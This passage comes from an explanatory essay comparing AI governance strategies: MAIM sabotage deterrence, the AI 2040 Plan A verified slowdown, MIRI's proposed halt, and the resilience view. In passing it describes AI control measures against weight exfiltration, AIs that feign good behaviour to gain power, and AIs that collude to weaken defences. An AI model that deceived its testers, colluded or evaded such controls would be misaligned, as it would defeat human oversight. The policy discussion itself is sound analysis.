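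The policy is meant to make this situation safer. Without preparation, a state might attack because it misread what a rival was doing, or the rival might mistake a limited attack for the start of a war. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain in advance what they would object to and how they would respond. They compare this with the Cold War, when the superpowers had to work to keep nuclear deterrence stable. They say in their answers to common questions that they are not advocating attacks on data centres.

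A reader who commented on the launch post complained that the paper, like *Situational Awareness*, presents things its authors want as inevitable. But either the description or the policy could be right without the other. States might be ready to sabotage each other's projects even if the proposed measures failed to keep the peace, and the measures might be sensible even if no state is ready yet.

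### From observation to sabotage

A state first has to find out what its rival is doing. Large data centres are visible from outside, but learning what they are for requires spies, hackers or, if the rival agrees, inspectors. Hendrycks and Khoja think intelligence agencies will do much of this anyway, since spying on a rival's technology is part of their job.

The state then has to decide whether the project is destabilising. The threat of sabotage is aimed at bids for unilateral dominance and is not meant to cover ordinary commercial services or every military use of AI. The clearest sign of such a bid would be an intelligence recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja give the example of a huge fleet of AI systems that engineer the next generation without human researchers.

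If the state decides to act, it can choose from a rising scale of responses, which Hendrycks and colleagues call an escalation ladder:

1. Intelligence agencies use espionage to learn how the project works and where it is vulnerable.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage a training run, so that the finished system performs badly and the developers may not know why.
3. The state turns to open cyberattacks, for example on a data centre's cooling or power supply.
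4. It uses missiles or other weapons against the data centres. The authors think that this is probably unnecessary.
5. In the worst case, it moves to wider hostilities or threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

In this proposal, a "maiming attack" is an attack on a rival's AI project. Milder attacks may delay a project without causing a public crisis, and also serve as a warning to the rival that worse could follow.

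The threat of sabotage is meant to prevent the project from starting. A government that expects its rivals to disable a project before completion has much less reason to pay for it. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a summary in the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter, suggests that the threat alone could be enough.

In a simple model of this kind of deterrence, a state values dominance at V, an attempt to gain it costs C, and a rival has a chance s of stopping the attempt in time. The attempt is worthwhile only if (1 − s)V is greater than C. If dominance is worth 10 and the attempt costs 2, the state should go ahead as long as s is below 80 per cent. Better tools for sabotage raise s, and the expense of protecting a project against them raises C. Both changes would lower the value of racing alone in Katzke and Futerman's game, where that value largely determined how much trust the two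 sides needed.

MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in when the response comes. Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as preemption, because a state disables the dangerous project before anyone can use the result, and they compare it with American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. Under MAD, a state retaliates after an attack, so it needs weapons that survive the attack and must know who was responsible. A saboteur under MAIM can remain anonymous, since a government that expects sabotage has reason to hesitate even if it could not prove who did it.

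### Nonproliferation and competitiveness

Deterrence is one of three parts of the strategy. It works only against actors who can be found and have something to lose, so Hendrycks and colleagues also want nonproliferation to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Terrorists with capable AI might make biological weapons or attack power grids, and a threat to sabotage data centres would do little to stop them.

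Nonproliferation would cover chips, information and AI systems. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track the materials for nuclear weapons, by monitoring shipments, checking inventories and adding features that report a chip's location. Developers would guard their model weights, the numbers that store what a system has learned in training, because anyone who stole them could run the system. Companies would also add safeguards that detect and refuse malicious requests. The paper compares this with how firms that make DNA to order screen out requests for known pathogens.

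Hendrycks thinks rival powers could cooperate on much of this. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, he points out that the United States benefits when Russia keeps track of its own nuclear material, and he expects powerful states to want each other to keep track of their chips for the same reason. He considers security that could keep out a superpower extremely difficult to achieve and much less crucial than stopping terrorists and disloyal employees. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, treated such security as a main reason for government control.

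The third part, competitiveness, is meant to keep a state strong without a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues expect economic power to depend increasingly on how many AI chips a country has, because AI systems will do more of the work. They want the United States to make advanced chips at home, so that a crisis over Taiwan would not cut off the US supply, and to make it easier for AI scientists to immigrate. They also recommend adopting AI-enabled weapons, integrating AI carefully into military command, setting legal duties for AI agents and preparing for possible disruption from automation.

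Under MAIM, countries can still compete by building data centres, selling AI services and buying drones, but they have to stop short of any project that rivals would see as an attempt to dominate them. Staying competitive is also defensive, because powerful states would not accept falling far behind in AI.

### How to keep the arrangement stable

Hendrycks and colleagues propose several measures to make miscalculation less likely. Governments would explain their escalation ladders to one another, so that a state hit by a cyberattack could recognise it as an objection to one AI project. Better cyberweapons would make it easier to disable a project without using missiles. Companies would build large data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people.

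Inspections would help states distinguish a destabilising project from an ordinary one. A state could use its ability to sabotage a rival's data centre as leverage to demand access to it. But companies and governments don't want foreigners to see their code, so *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that AI systems could do the inspecting. In the version Hendrycks describes in his launch post, an AI would examine the code and report only whether the project complied. He says this would become possible only as the technology improves.

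States would also have to remain vulnerable to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend that states avoid protecting their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. If one state moved its largest data centre into a mountain, its rivals might conclude that they had to act before the move was complete. *AI 2040: Plan A* later made a similar vulnerability part of a negotiated deal.

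Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the stand-off to last for ever. They hope it will prevent a hurried attempt at recursive AI self-improvement in the near term. If humanity later chooses to attempt it, they want that to happen in a controlled environment, with extensive preparation and oversight, and without the competitive pressure that leads people to accept high risks.

### What the authors changed and clarified

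The wording became more cautious within weeks. The executive summary that Hendrycks posted at the launch, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, says that states "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects". In the version of the paper that Hendrycks and colleagues revised on 14 April 2025, states "may threaten to sabotage destabilizing AI projects for deterrence". The new wording refers to threatening sabotage rather than carrying it out, and it limits the targets to destabilizing projects, although the abstract still refers to "preventive sabotage".

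Hendrycks and Khoja defended the proposal more fully in a September 2025 essay, which Khoja thought might argue for deterrence better than the original paper did. By then, MIRI's *Refining MAIM* had argued that the proposal did not meet the conditions for stable deterrence, and other critics had questioned whether states would notice a dangerous project in time or dare to attack it.

Hendrycks and Khoja name an intelligence recursion as an activity worth deterring with a red line, a point at which a state would respond. They do not think red lines have to be exact from the start. American generals have said that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive it would have to be, and rivals seem unwilling to test the limit. Governments could begin with somewhat ambiguous red lines and clarify them through talks. But if the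 threshold were as vague as "AGI", rivals would not know what to avoid.

Critics also said that a recursion might produce superintelligence in days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months to years in most projections. If it turned out faster, states could use inspections to enforce an earlier limit.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM could be useful even if a state refused to give up its bid, because protecting the project would take money and time away from research. The state's refusal to negotiate would also give its rivals clearer evidence of its intentions. They still expect that a state would abandon its bid if it anticipated this response from its rivals.

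They also present deterrence as a way to reach an agreement. A wary government would accept a voluntary halt only if it could detect and stop cheating, and the tools of MAIM would let it do both. The aim is to delay destabilising projects "for some years", until states have a system they can verify.

### The assumptions MAIM needs

In the table, "stated" means that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang assert the assumption in the paper or say that states must achieve it. "Unstated" means that the plan needs the assumption but they take it for granted. Where only part of an assumption is stated, the table splits it in two.

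| Subject | What has to be true | In the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | States can find a rival's major AI projects through espionage or inspections. | Stated |
| Visibility | They recognise a dangerous project early enough to stop it. | Unstated |
| Agreed limits | Rivals have a similar understanding of which projects would provoke sabotage. | Stated, as a problem to solve |
| Ability to disrupt | States can disable a rival's project, and the rival cannot cheaply protect it. | Stated |
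| Ability to disrupt | The damage lasts long enough to matter, or the attacker can repeat it. | Unstated |
| Willingness to act | Leaders see a rival's superintelligence as a threat to their country's survival. | Stated |
| Willingness to act | They would attack a nuclear-armed rival on incomplete evidence. | Unstated |
| Control of escalation | Clear communication stops states from mistaking sabotage for the start of a wider war. | Stated |
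| Control of escalation | A state that understands the attack correctly still chooses not to retaliate in a way that widens the conflict. | Unstated |
| Assurance that restraint will be rewarded | States can continue with ordinary uses of AI without provoking sabotage. | Stated |
| Assurance that restraint will be rewarded | A state that gives up its bid can trust its rivals not to attack anyway or keep adding demands. | Unstated |

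## The case for a verified slowdown or halt

Hendrycks and Khoja wanted deterrence to delay dangerous projects until states had a system they could verify. Two proposals describe such a system. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, would let AI development continue slowly under rules, with the United States and China jointly checking compliance, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 rather than 2030. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would halt development until people know how to build superintelligence safely. Because neither proposal assumes that the two countries trust each other, both try to make cheating easy to detect. Plan A also tries to keep either country from gaining by it.

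### A recommendation in the form of a story

*AI 2027*, a scenario from the non-profit AI Futures Project, was a forecast. The announcement of the group's new scenario, *AI 2040*, calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". The story depends on the American government making good choices. Scott Alexander (2026) explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the scenario simply assumes the United States has foresight and determination. Every other country in the scenario follows its own interests, even when that means trying to thwart America. Alexander wrote some of the scenario's text but speaks only for himself.

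The objection that no American president would propose such a deal makes the plan less likely but doesn't undermine its logic. The objection that China would refuse or cheat is more damaging, because the plan's portrayal of China is presented as realistic.

TheZvi (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, reports that many readers struggled to tell which details of the plan are aspirational and which are realistic, and that the lead author, Thomas Larsen, referred them to a supplement that separates the two. Broadly, *Plan A* recommends that governments adopt the plan and predicts what would follow if they did. Some unattractive details are included for realism. For example, each American adult in the scenario receives a $45,000 dividend from AI profits in 2032, while people elsewhere receive an average of $1,200, which the authors call "a concession to political reality".

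### The deal, step by step

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes a scenario in which American companies are about to automate AI research by 2029. The US president proposes that the United States and China stop racing, and China agrees. The rules for the first year are deliberately crude so that they are easy to check. All new training stops, but companies can still run the models they already have. Each country fits devices in the other's data centres to confirm that nobody is training a new model. Companies previously could not stop without losing ground to one another, but a company loses much less if its rivals stop at the same time.

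The two governments would also take joint control of new chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, nearly all in the United States, China or countries that depend heavily on one of the two. A single Dutch company makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. Washington and Beijing would tell the chip makers to sell only to licensed customers and send inspectors to their factories. A manufacturer that accepted a high offer from an unlicensed buyer would risk the rest of its business.

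Existing chips are harder to find. In the scenario, companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, a unit based on a powerful Nvidia chip, declare them first. Within a year the search covers every company that holds more than about 2,800. Around 1 per cent of sales still cannot be traced, mostly because chips were smuggled or retired. Satellite images help to find half of these. To find the rest, both governments offer cash and an amnesty to smugglers who come forward. Alexander says the team expects to find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, while in the scenario each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 per cent.

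The missing half per cent is still a lot of chips, about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Hamamoto gives 2,800 H100-equivalents as 0.001 per cent of the world's compute, which puts the total at about 280 million. But the legal stock grows quickly. The scenario has 60 billion H100-equivalents by 2034, so a hoard of 1.4 million would shrink from one part in 200 to about one in 43,000 unless its owner managed to add to it.

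Nearly all the known chips then go into licensed data centres, where the other side's auditors can check how they are used. Alexander thinks the monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, put the initial cost of the hardware at less than $10 billion, and the cost for each new data centre at 0.1 to 1 per cent of its price. Monitoring is meant to reduce each government's fear of being overtaken. In Katzke and Futerman's example, that fear was the reason for going ahead with a dangerous project.

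Counting chips doesn't show inspectors what researchers have discovered, so Plan A also makes companies publish almost all their research. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the rule as letting anyone see whatever any AI researcher can see and run any experiment any researcher can run. Customers' data would stay private, and the model weights would be locked away even from the researchers. A company would have less reason to rush towards a breakthrough that its rivals could copy at once. Those rivals would also have the expertise to spot a dangerous shortcut and a commercial reason to report it. Publication would also make it harder for a company to hide a loyalty to itself in an AI that an army later uses.

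The first of these effects may be weak, because researchers like to publish, and a company that let them might recruit better ones and move faster. According to a reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement, Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, accepted this argument on a podcast and said that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation. Planned Obsolescence also notes that the rule would wipe out extremely valuable trade secrets and erase much of the United States' lead over China.

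That regulation is a shared ceiling on what AI systems can do. The two countries raise it together at the same rate, and each enforces it on its own companies, which can still train and sell models below the ceiling. A government can then pause for safety without worrying that its rival will use the time to get ahead. The plan relies more on extra compute than on better algorithms, because a government can switch off a data centre but cannot take back a leaked algorithm.

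In 2035, when AI systems match the best human experts in every field, the ceiling on AI capabilities stops rising. Huge numbers of these systems then work on alignment. Nobody knows yet whether they can be trusted, so the plan relies on control, which means preventing an AI from doing serious harm even if it tries to. Alexander describes guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries that monitor for suspicious behaviour. In 2040 regulators cautiously let development continue to superintelligence.

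Other countries also have reasons to join, because those that follow the rules get access to the AI systems, data centres on their own territory and a share of the wealth. The United States gets 35 per cent of compute and robots, China gets 20 per cent and everyone else gets 45 per cent. The dividend gives American voters a stake in the arrangement, although its economics are contested. Hamamoto quotes James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, who doubts that the economy could grow by 50 per cent in one year outside "science fantasy". A smaller dividend would weaken the incentive for voters, but the chip controls and inspections could stay the same.

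### Mutually Assured Compute Destruction

This new compute would make a collapse of the deal more dangerous. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that the two countries could restart the race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as before. He therefore wants any data centres built since the deal to be destroyed if the deal breaks down. The scenario calls this Mutually Assured Compute Destruction (MACD).

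Each side builds its new data centres within easy reach of the other's armed forces, China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. In Hamamoto's account, if the deal collapses, the United States and Canada move to seize the Chinese data centres, and China destroys them to keep them out of American hands. The reverse happens in Mongolia. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes a more direct version, in which each side destroys the other's data centres if it detects a violation. The chips would also need encrypted "continue" messages from the rival country, which could stop sending them. Chip factories and robots would be confined to special zones that the rival could also destroy.

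MACD turns the vulnerability that MAIM relies on into a term of the deal. A government planning a secret sprint to superintelligence would have to expect to lose its data centres before it finished. The threat's credibility depends on the rival's willingness to carry it out, since doing so would mean giving up its own data centres too.

Both countries also keep some chips in "cold storage", beyond the reach of MACD. According to Forethought, these match the countries' compute before the deal, with 80 per cent belonging to the United States and 8 per cent to China. The United States has a little under twice as much compute as China while the deal lasts, but would have ten times as much after MACD. It can therefore share compute without permanently giving up its earlier lead in compute. It would not regain its lead in algorithms, because those would be public.

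### Why China might sign, and why the delay is about a decade

The forecast argues that China would agree for some of the same reasons as the United States. In the scenario, its leaders worry about job losses, social unrest and an AI that nobody controls, and they fear what the United States might do to them if it reached superintelligence first. Alexander adds that China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. This argument works even if Chinese leaders care little about AI safety, but they must believe that they are behind and unlikely to catch up. The United States would give up its lead in a tie. In the story, it agrees because it has lost control of events at home and cannot regulate its own companies for fear of China.

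Alexander gives four reasons for not making the delay much longer:

- Arms-control agreements tend to break down. Russia and the United States limited their nuclear weapons for decades under START and New START, but the arrangement was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.
- A country that had hidden 1.5 per cent of its compute could eventually use it to gain a decisive advantage. The team calculates that this would take more than a decade.
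- Chips and algorithms keep improving. Once a university's computers are powerful enough to train a dangerous AI, inspectors will no longer be able to find every project.
- Delay leaves the world exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that advanced AI might help to prevent.

The first reason depends heavily on how long a deal would last. A deal with a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year would have a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten years (0.95¹⁰) but only an 8 per cent chance of lasting fifty. If the annual risk were 1 per cent, the chances would be 90 and 61 per cent. Someone who expects the lower risk has much less reason to hurry.

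2040 is not a strict deadline either. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that the pause could continue indefinitely if researchers had not solved alignment. He thinks a decade would probably be too short for humans working alone, but that a billion trustworthy AI researchers might finish in a few years. The schedule therefore depends on getting honest help from systems that people are still learning to trust. If that help came late, the plan would have to extend into the years when its authors expect the deal to be at risk.

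### How likely the authors think it is

Hamamoto reports that five of the six authors estimated the chance that Plan A will happen, with estimates ranging from 3 to 15 per cent. The interview published by Rodriguez and Cox gives 5 to 20 per cent for Plan A "or something like it". Even under Plan A, the authors' individual estimates of the chance of an AI takeover range from 19 to 30 per cent. In the interview, Kokotajlo put the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent and compared it to Russian roulette, but he thinks every alternative is worse.

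Kokotajlo has changed his mind about the order of events and now wants the United States to regulate its own companies before inviting China to do the same. Chinese developers train their systems partly on the outputs of American ones and benefit when American methods leak, so he expects a slowdown in the United States to slow China too. If he is right, the United States would lose less by slowing down alone than Katzke and Futerman assumed. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, he proposed cutting the share of compute that leading companies spend on AI research from about half to around 10 per cent.

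### The alternatives to Plan A

The scenario also describes what happens if the president chooses differently in 2029. The plan letters come from Greenblatt (2025), who used them for plans that provided progressively less time for safety work, from ten years under Plan A to between two and nine months under Plan C. He later became one of the scenario's authors. Eli Lifland compares the plans in a supplement, and the table gives his estimates as Hamamoto reports them. "Takeoff" is the time from AI that can automate coding to AI that could take over the world. The last column combines the estimates of five authors.

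| Plan | What the United States does | Takeoff | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees a verified slowdown with China | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotages China and spends the lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Slows its own companies by regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
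| C | Lets the leading company spend some of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D | Races, with at least 1% of resources for safety | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |
| S | Seeks an indefinite halt | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate | No separate estimate |

Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than B, C or D. Greenblatt's earlier post put the risk of takeover under Plan A at only 7 per cent, which is one sign of how uncertain these estimates are.

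In Plan B, the president merges the leading American laboratories into one project and makes other countries choose between joining and becoming adversaries. The United States refuses to admit foreign inspectors, so nobody outside can check what the project is doing. Cyberattacks lead to physical sabotage, and by 2031 the president faces pressure either to hand control to the AIs or to risk war. Plan B is more aggressive than MAIM, because the United States seeks dominance for itself. It carries a high risk of war, yet on Lifland's figures it is only five points better than C+ at avoiding a takeover and no better at producing a great future.

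Plan C fails to become Plan A because China insists on inspections and the United States refuses. The leading American company pauses reluctantly, then resumes when its competitors catch up. Among the authors, Larsen and Kokotajlo put the chance of an AI takeover under Plan C at about 70 per cent, while Greenblatt puts it at about 20 per cent. If Greenblatt is right, the risk of takeover under Plan C is about the same as in the authors' more hopeful estimates for Plan A, although the two sets of estimates may not assume the same conditions. The case for an international deal would then depend more on preventing war and stopping a president or chief executive from becoming a dictator.

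Plan D is roughly what companies are doing now, and all five authors consider it the most likely. In the scenario, AI automates coding in early 2030 and superintelligence arrives a year later. The authors call the plan "atrocious". They expect companies to lose control of their AI systems, and fear that even obedient systems would tempt their owners to seize power. Other nuclear states might also go to war when they realised what was about to happen.

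### The case for a halt

The forecast is much more sympathetic to Plan S, and says it might be better than Plan A. In its scenario, a new president seeks a global moratorium and China agrees. Governments track most of the world's AI chips and ban large training runs and research into better algorithms. People can still use existing models, and have about twice as much access to them because data centres no longer use compute for training. Secret projects appear, but AI research becomes as taboo as human cloning, and progress is at least ten times slower than before. Plan S is also simpler than Plan A, so regulators have fewer chances to get it wrong.

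MIRI's researchers developed the idea into a draft international agreement, which they released in November 2025 and published in 2026. It would prevent anyone from developing superintelligence until it could be done safely. It would limit how much compute developers can use to train a model, require AI chips to be tracked so that governments can enforce the limit, and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence.

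Each of these rules would be weak without the others. A limit on training would be hard to enforce if nobody knew where the chips were. It would also become less effective as algorithms improved. If the compute needed to train an equally capable system fell by two-thirds each year, then after four years a training run at the legal limit would achieve as much as one 81 times larger would have at the start. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or stop the research that was improving the algorithms.

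The three rules affect different groups. A company has less reason to race if it cannot legally train the winning model, and a government has less reason to fear a rival whose chips it can count. A researcher who might have worked on more efficient algorithms has to work on something else. Researchers are the hardest to monitor because developing an algorithm doesn't require a factory and can't be seen by satellite.

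MIRI's researchers acknowledge that the agreement would have drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Inspections might expose sensitive information. The agreement would also create some openings for authoritarian rule, though the researchers think this risk is smaller than on the current path. They accept these drawbacks because they consider a race to superintelligence more dangerous.

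MIRI has also suggested a way to begin before governments agree that a halt is necessary. Countries would first build the ability to monitor and restrict dangerous AI activities, which MIRI calls an "off switch", and decide later whether to use it. A government that doubted the danger might support this as a precaution, although it would still have to accept much of the monitoring.

### Where the two proposals part

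Plan A and MIRI's agreement both track chips and restrict training, but they differ on research. Plan A makes research public so that outsiders can find dangerous practices and governments can ban them. MIRI wants to prevent the dangerous work. One reader who favoured much tighter restrictions told the AI Futures Project that free publication had driven most of the progress in AI, and that somebody might publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. The project replied that Plan A also tries to slow algorithmic progress, and that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

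One reader proposed that only vetted researchers should see advanced work, with Chinese officials stationed in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another reader pointed out that both governments would then know about any very efficient algorithm, and each could run it in secret. A ban that prevented anyone from discovering such an algorithm would avoid this problem, but it would be hard to tell whether the ban had worked.

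Plan A and a halt also differ on hardware. Plan A keeps adding chips, partly to make any secret project insignificant beside the legal ones. Under a halt, the same project would matter more. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips. It would give little advantage under Plan A, but if everyone else had halted, it might be close to producing superintelligence after a decade of secret research.

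A commenter suggested solving this by dismantling the chip industry. Governments would destroy many existing AI chips, along with the advanced chip factories and the machines that equip them. The commenter estimated that if the agreement collapsed, rebuilding the industry and training advanced AI again would take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to negotiate another deal. Hidden chips would also wear out. The project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, though it still worried about secret projects and about how little alignment research could achieve if AI systems stopped improving.

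That last worry reflects the deepest disagreement. Plan A calls for AI systems at the level of top experts because it expects them to do most of the work on alignment. Under Plan S, humans would have more time but weaker AI tools. If the halt collapsed within a decade or so, which Plan A considers plausible, the race would resume with less safety work done than under Plan A.

Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that the tools would help. In comments quoted by TheZvi, he predicts that humans and AIs working together on alignment would probably agree on wrong answers. He thinks the right answer is probably that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like current methods, and that people who had planned for a decade to build it might not listen. But he doesn't think attempting Plan A would necessarily be fatal, because it might produce evidence alarming enough to make world leaders switch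 to Plan S.

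## The case for resilience and gradual adaptation

Soares fears that people could plan for a decade and still choose the wrong answer. Other critics object to any strategy that stakes so much on one view of the future, whether the strategy is to win a race, threaten sabotage or sign a grand agreement. They want governments to strengthen society against many kinds of shock and to correct course as they learn. The fullest statement of this position is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its effects on society to take decades.

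On this view, countries have much less reason to race. A country gains from AI when its companies and public services use it well, and Narayanan and Kapoor cite Jeffrey Ding's finding that countries differ greatly in how well they do this. A lead of a few months in building models would then matter little. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that governments gain by neglecting safety, since a badly tested system mostly harms the country that uses it. Nuclear power produced no race like the one between the superpowers to build nuclear weapons, because its dangers were local and provoked a backlash at home. As Narayanan and Kapoor say, the comparison leaves out military AI, so it doesn't answer Aschenbrenner's argument about weapons.

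### Fast research and slow change

Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change because people take time to adopt technology. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, until their owners redesigned them around production lines. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because engineers could not safely let them learn from crashes. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours.

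Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because companies would still have to build products, win customers' trust and reorganise their work. They could therefore be right even if AI soon automates AI research. Their argument is weaker against an AI that can do great harm before anyone outside its developer adopts it. In *AI 2027*, the AI designs its successor inside the company that built it, where no hospital or regulator can slow it down.

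Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations give a system important responsibilities only after it has performed well on lesser ones. A robot that stole paperclips because someone had told it to fetch them quickly would never be put in charge of a factory. But an AI that behaved well in order to gain more power would pass these tests. They consider such deception an engineering problem, which developers can address by examining the system's internals and using other AIs to detect it. If superintelligence arrived within a few years, developers would have only that long to solve the problem.

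### Choosing policies without trusting a forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor call slow change their median expectation, not a certainty. They recommend that governments choose robust policies, meaning ones that help, or at least do no harm, even if their main assumptions are wrong. They reject the alternative of multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and choosing the policy with the highest total, on the grounds that the probabilities have no sound basis for AI. Car insurers have records of similar accidents and poker players have an exact model of the game, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

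An invented example shows what this rule can cost. The numbers are the value of each policy in two possible futures:

| Policy | AI is a normal technology | Superintelligence arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience | 3 | 1 |
| Strict limits on who can build AI | −4 | 10 |

If p is the chance of superintelligence, resilience has an expected value of 3 − 2p and strict limits have one of 14p − 4, so the limits are better only if p is above about 44 per cent. If experts' estimates range from 1 to 60 per cent, the calculation gives no clear answer, but resilience is the more robust choice because it helps in both futures. Suppose, however, that the limits would prevent human extinction, and we raise their value in the superintelligence case from 10 to 1,000. The limits are then better whenever p is above about 0.7 per cent, and a government that still chose resilience would be accepting a very large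 risk to avoid a modest loss. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the 1,000 is no better founded than the probabilities, and that strict limits might make a catastrophe more likely.

Governments can also adopt many resilience measures without giving up stricter ones. Narayanan and Kapoor describe "no regret" policies that would help however AI develops. These include early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, compulsory reporting of harmful incidents, more technical expertise in government and support for a free press. Aschenbrenner, Hendrycks and Kokotajlo could each accept most of these policies, and a short timeline makes them more urgent.

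The disputed measures are releasing open models, encouraging competition between developers and dividing authority among several regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that these could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend the measures cautiously and want governments to be ready to change course. A government could merge its regulators later, but it could not recall a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

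Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to reduce the uncertainty itself. They compare catastrophic misalignment to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements settled the question, and research might likewise show whether AI systems tend to pursue power against their developers' wishes. But AI researchers may have less time than the seven years the astronomers had. They also learn partly by building more capable systems, whereas the astronomers could study the asteroid without changing its course.

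### The weakness of a single barrier

On policy, Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the other strategies mainly over nonproliferation, which tries to limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI. Its tools include export controls, licences for developers and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download. They argue that knowledge of how to build capable models is already widespread and that better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost, so governments would have to watch more and more people to keep access equally limited.

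The barrier could fail if a thief published a model's weights or an adversary learned to train its own, and the damage could be greater because everyone had relied on it. Concentrating the market also gives many users the same weakness. Worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows, and a flaw in a dominant AI model could likewise expose every product built on it. Fewer companies at the frontier would also mean fewer researchers with the deep access that safety work requires.

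Kapoor and Narayanan developed the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson had asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) whether AI was a normal technology, and concluded that its dangers justified extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse, since a criminal doesn't have to reorganise a company before using AI. Their case on misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from each new ability.

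Kapoor and Narayanan draw their evidence mainly from computer security. Programs that search software for flaws have outperformed unaided humans for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders benefited because they could run the programs on their own systems and repair the flaws they found. In the early days of the internet, by contrast, 15-year-olds could for a time bring down leading shopping sites. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk again unless somebody pays to protect them. In biology, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, since a terrorist needs equipment and practical skill as well as information.

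Kapoor and Narayanan think nonproliferation can delay the spread of dangerous abilities by a few months at most. Nuclear controls were enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, and they see no equivalent for AI. Supporters of Plan A would say advanced chips are the equivalent, because few factories can make them. Even a few months could be valuable in a fast transition, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that controlled early access to a new model might give defenders time to prepare.

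Their political objection is that governments given emergency powers over one technology may keep them for the next. This objection doesn't depend on how fast AI advances. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and proposed giving itself access to private messages. Court rulings and executive action eventually reversed these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. If AI is more powerful than encryption, government control over who may use it is also more dangerous.

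Resilience also has an incentive problem. It requires legislators, agencies, hospitals and many others to spend money on dangers that may never reach them, while a president can restrict a few AI companies by order. Kapoor and Narayanan say this makes extraordinary measures tempting, and that the US government has done little even about proposals both sides support. They call for better ordinary policymaking but don't identify what would make these actors behave differently, so by the test applied to the other strategies, this part of the plan relies on goodwill.

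### Buterin's question about defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, responded to *AI 2027* in a July 2025 essay on his website, which Kokotajlo (2025) shared for discussion in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. In the scenario's race ending, an AI kills humanity with biological weapons after a period of extraordinary scientific progress. Buterin accepts the fast progress for the sake of argument, but asks why defences in biology, computer security and persuasion stay roughly where they are while attacks improve dramatically.

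This is a model of strategic criticism because it would still apply if every date in *AI 2027* were right. It points out that the scenario depends on assuming that only the attacker adapts. Science that makes it possible to design a new plague may also make it possible to detect one early and produce a vaccine quickly. If AI can find flaws in software, the software's owners can use AI to repair them. The attack might still succeed, but *AI 2027* would have to show how it got past defenders who had also improved.

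One reply to Buterin's argument is that AI systems would design the defences. In the race ending, the most capable AIs cooperate with one another, so they could omit or weaken a crucial protection. His argument is therefore strongest in a world with several independent developers, whose AIs check each other's work and do not collude. Defenders also need time to install what they invent. An AI might design a better air filter in an afternoon, but workers would still have to fit it in millions of buildings. An attacker might need to release a pathogen in only a few cities.

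Forecasters should model both attackers and defenders even if the timeline is short. Whether defenders can keep up, though, depends on who controls the best AIs and how much protection is already in place when dangerous ones arrive.

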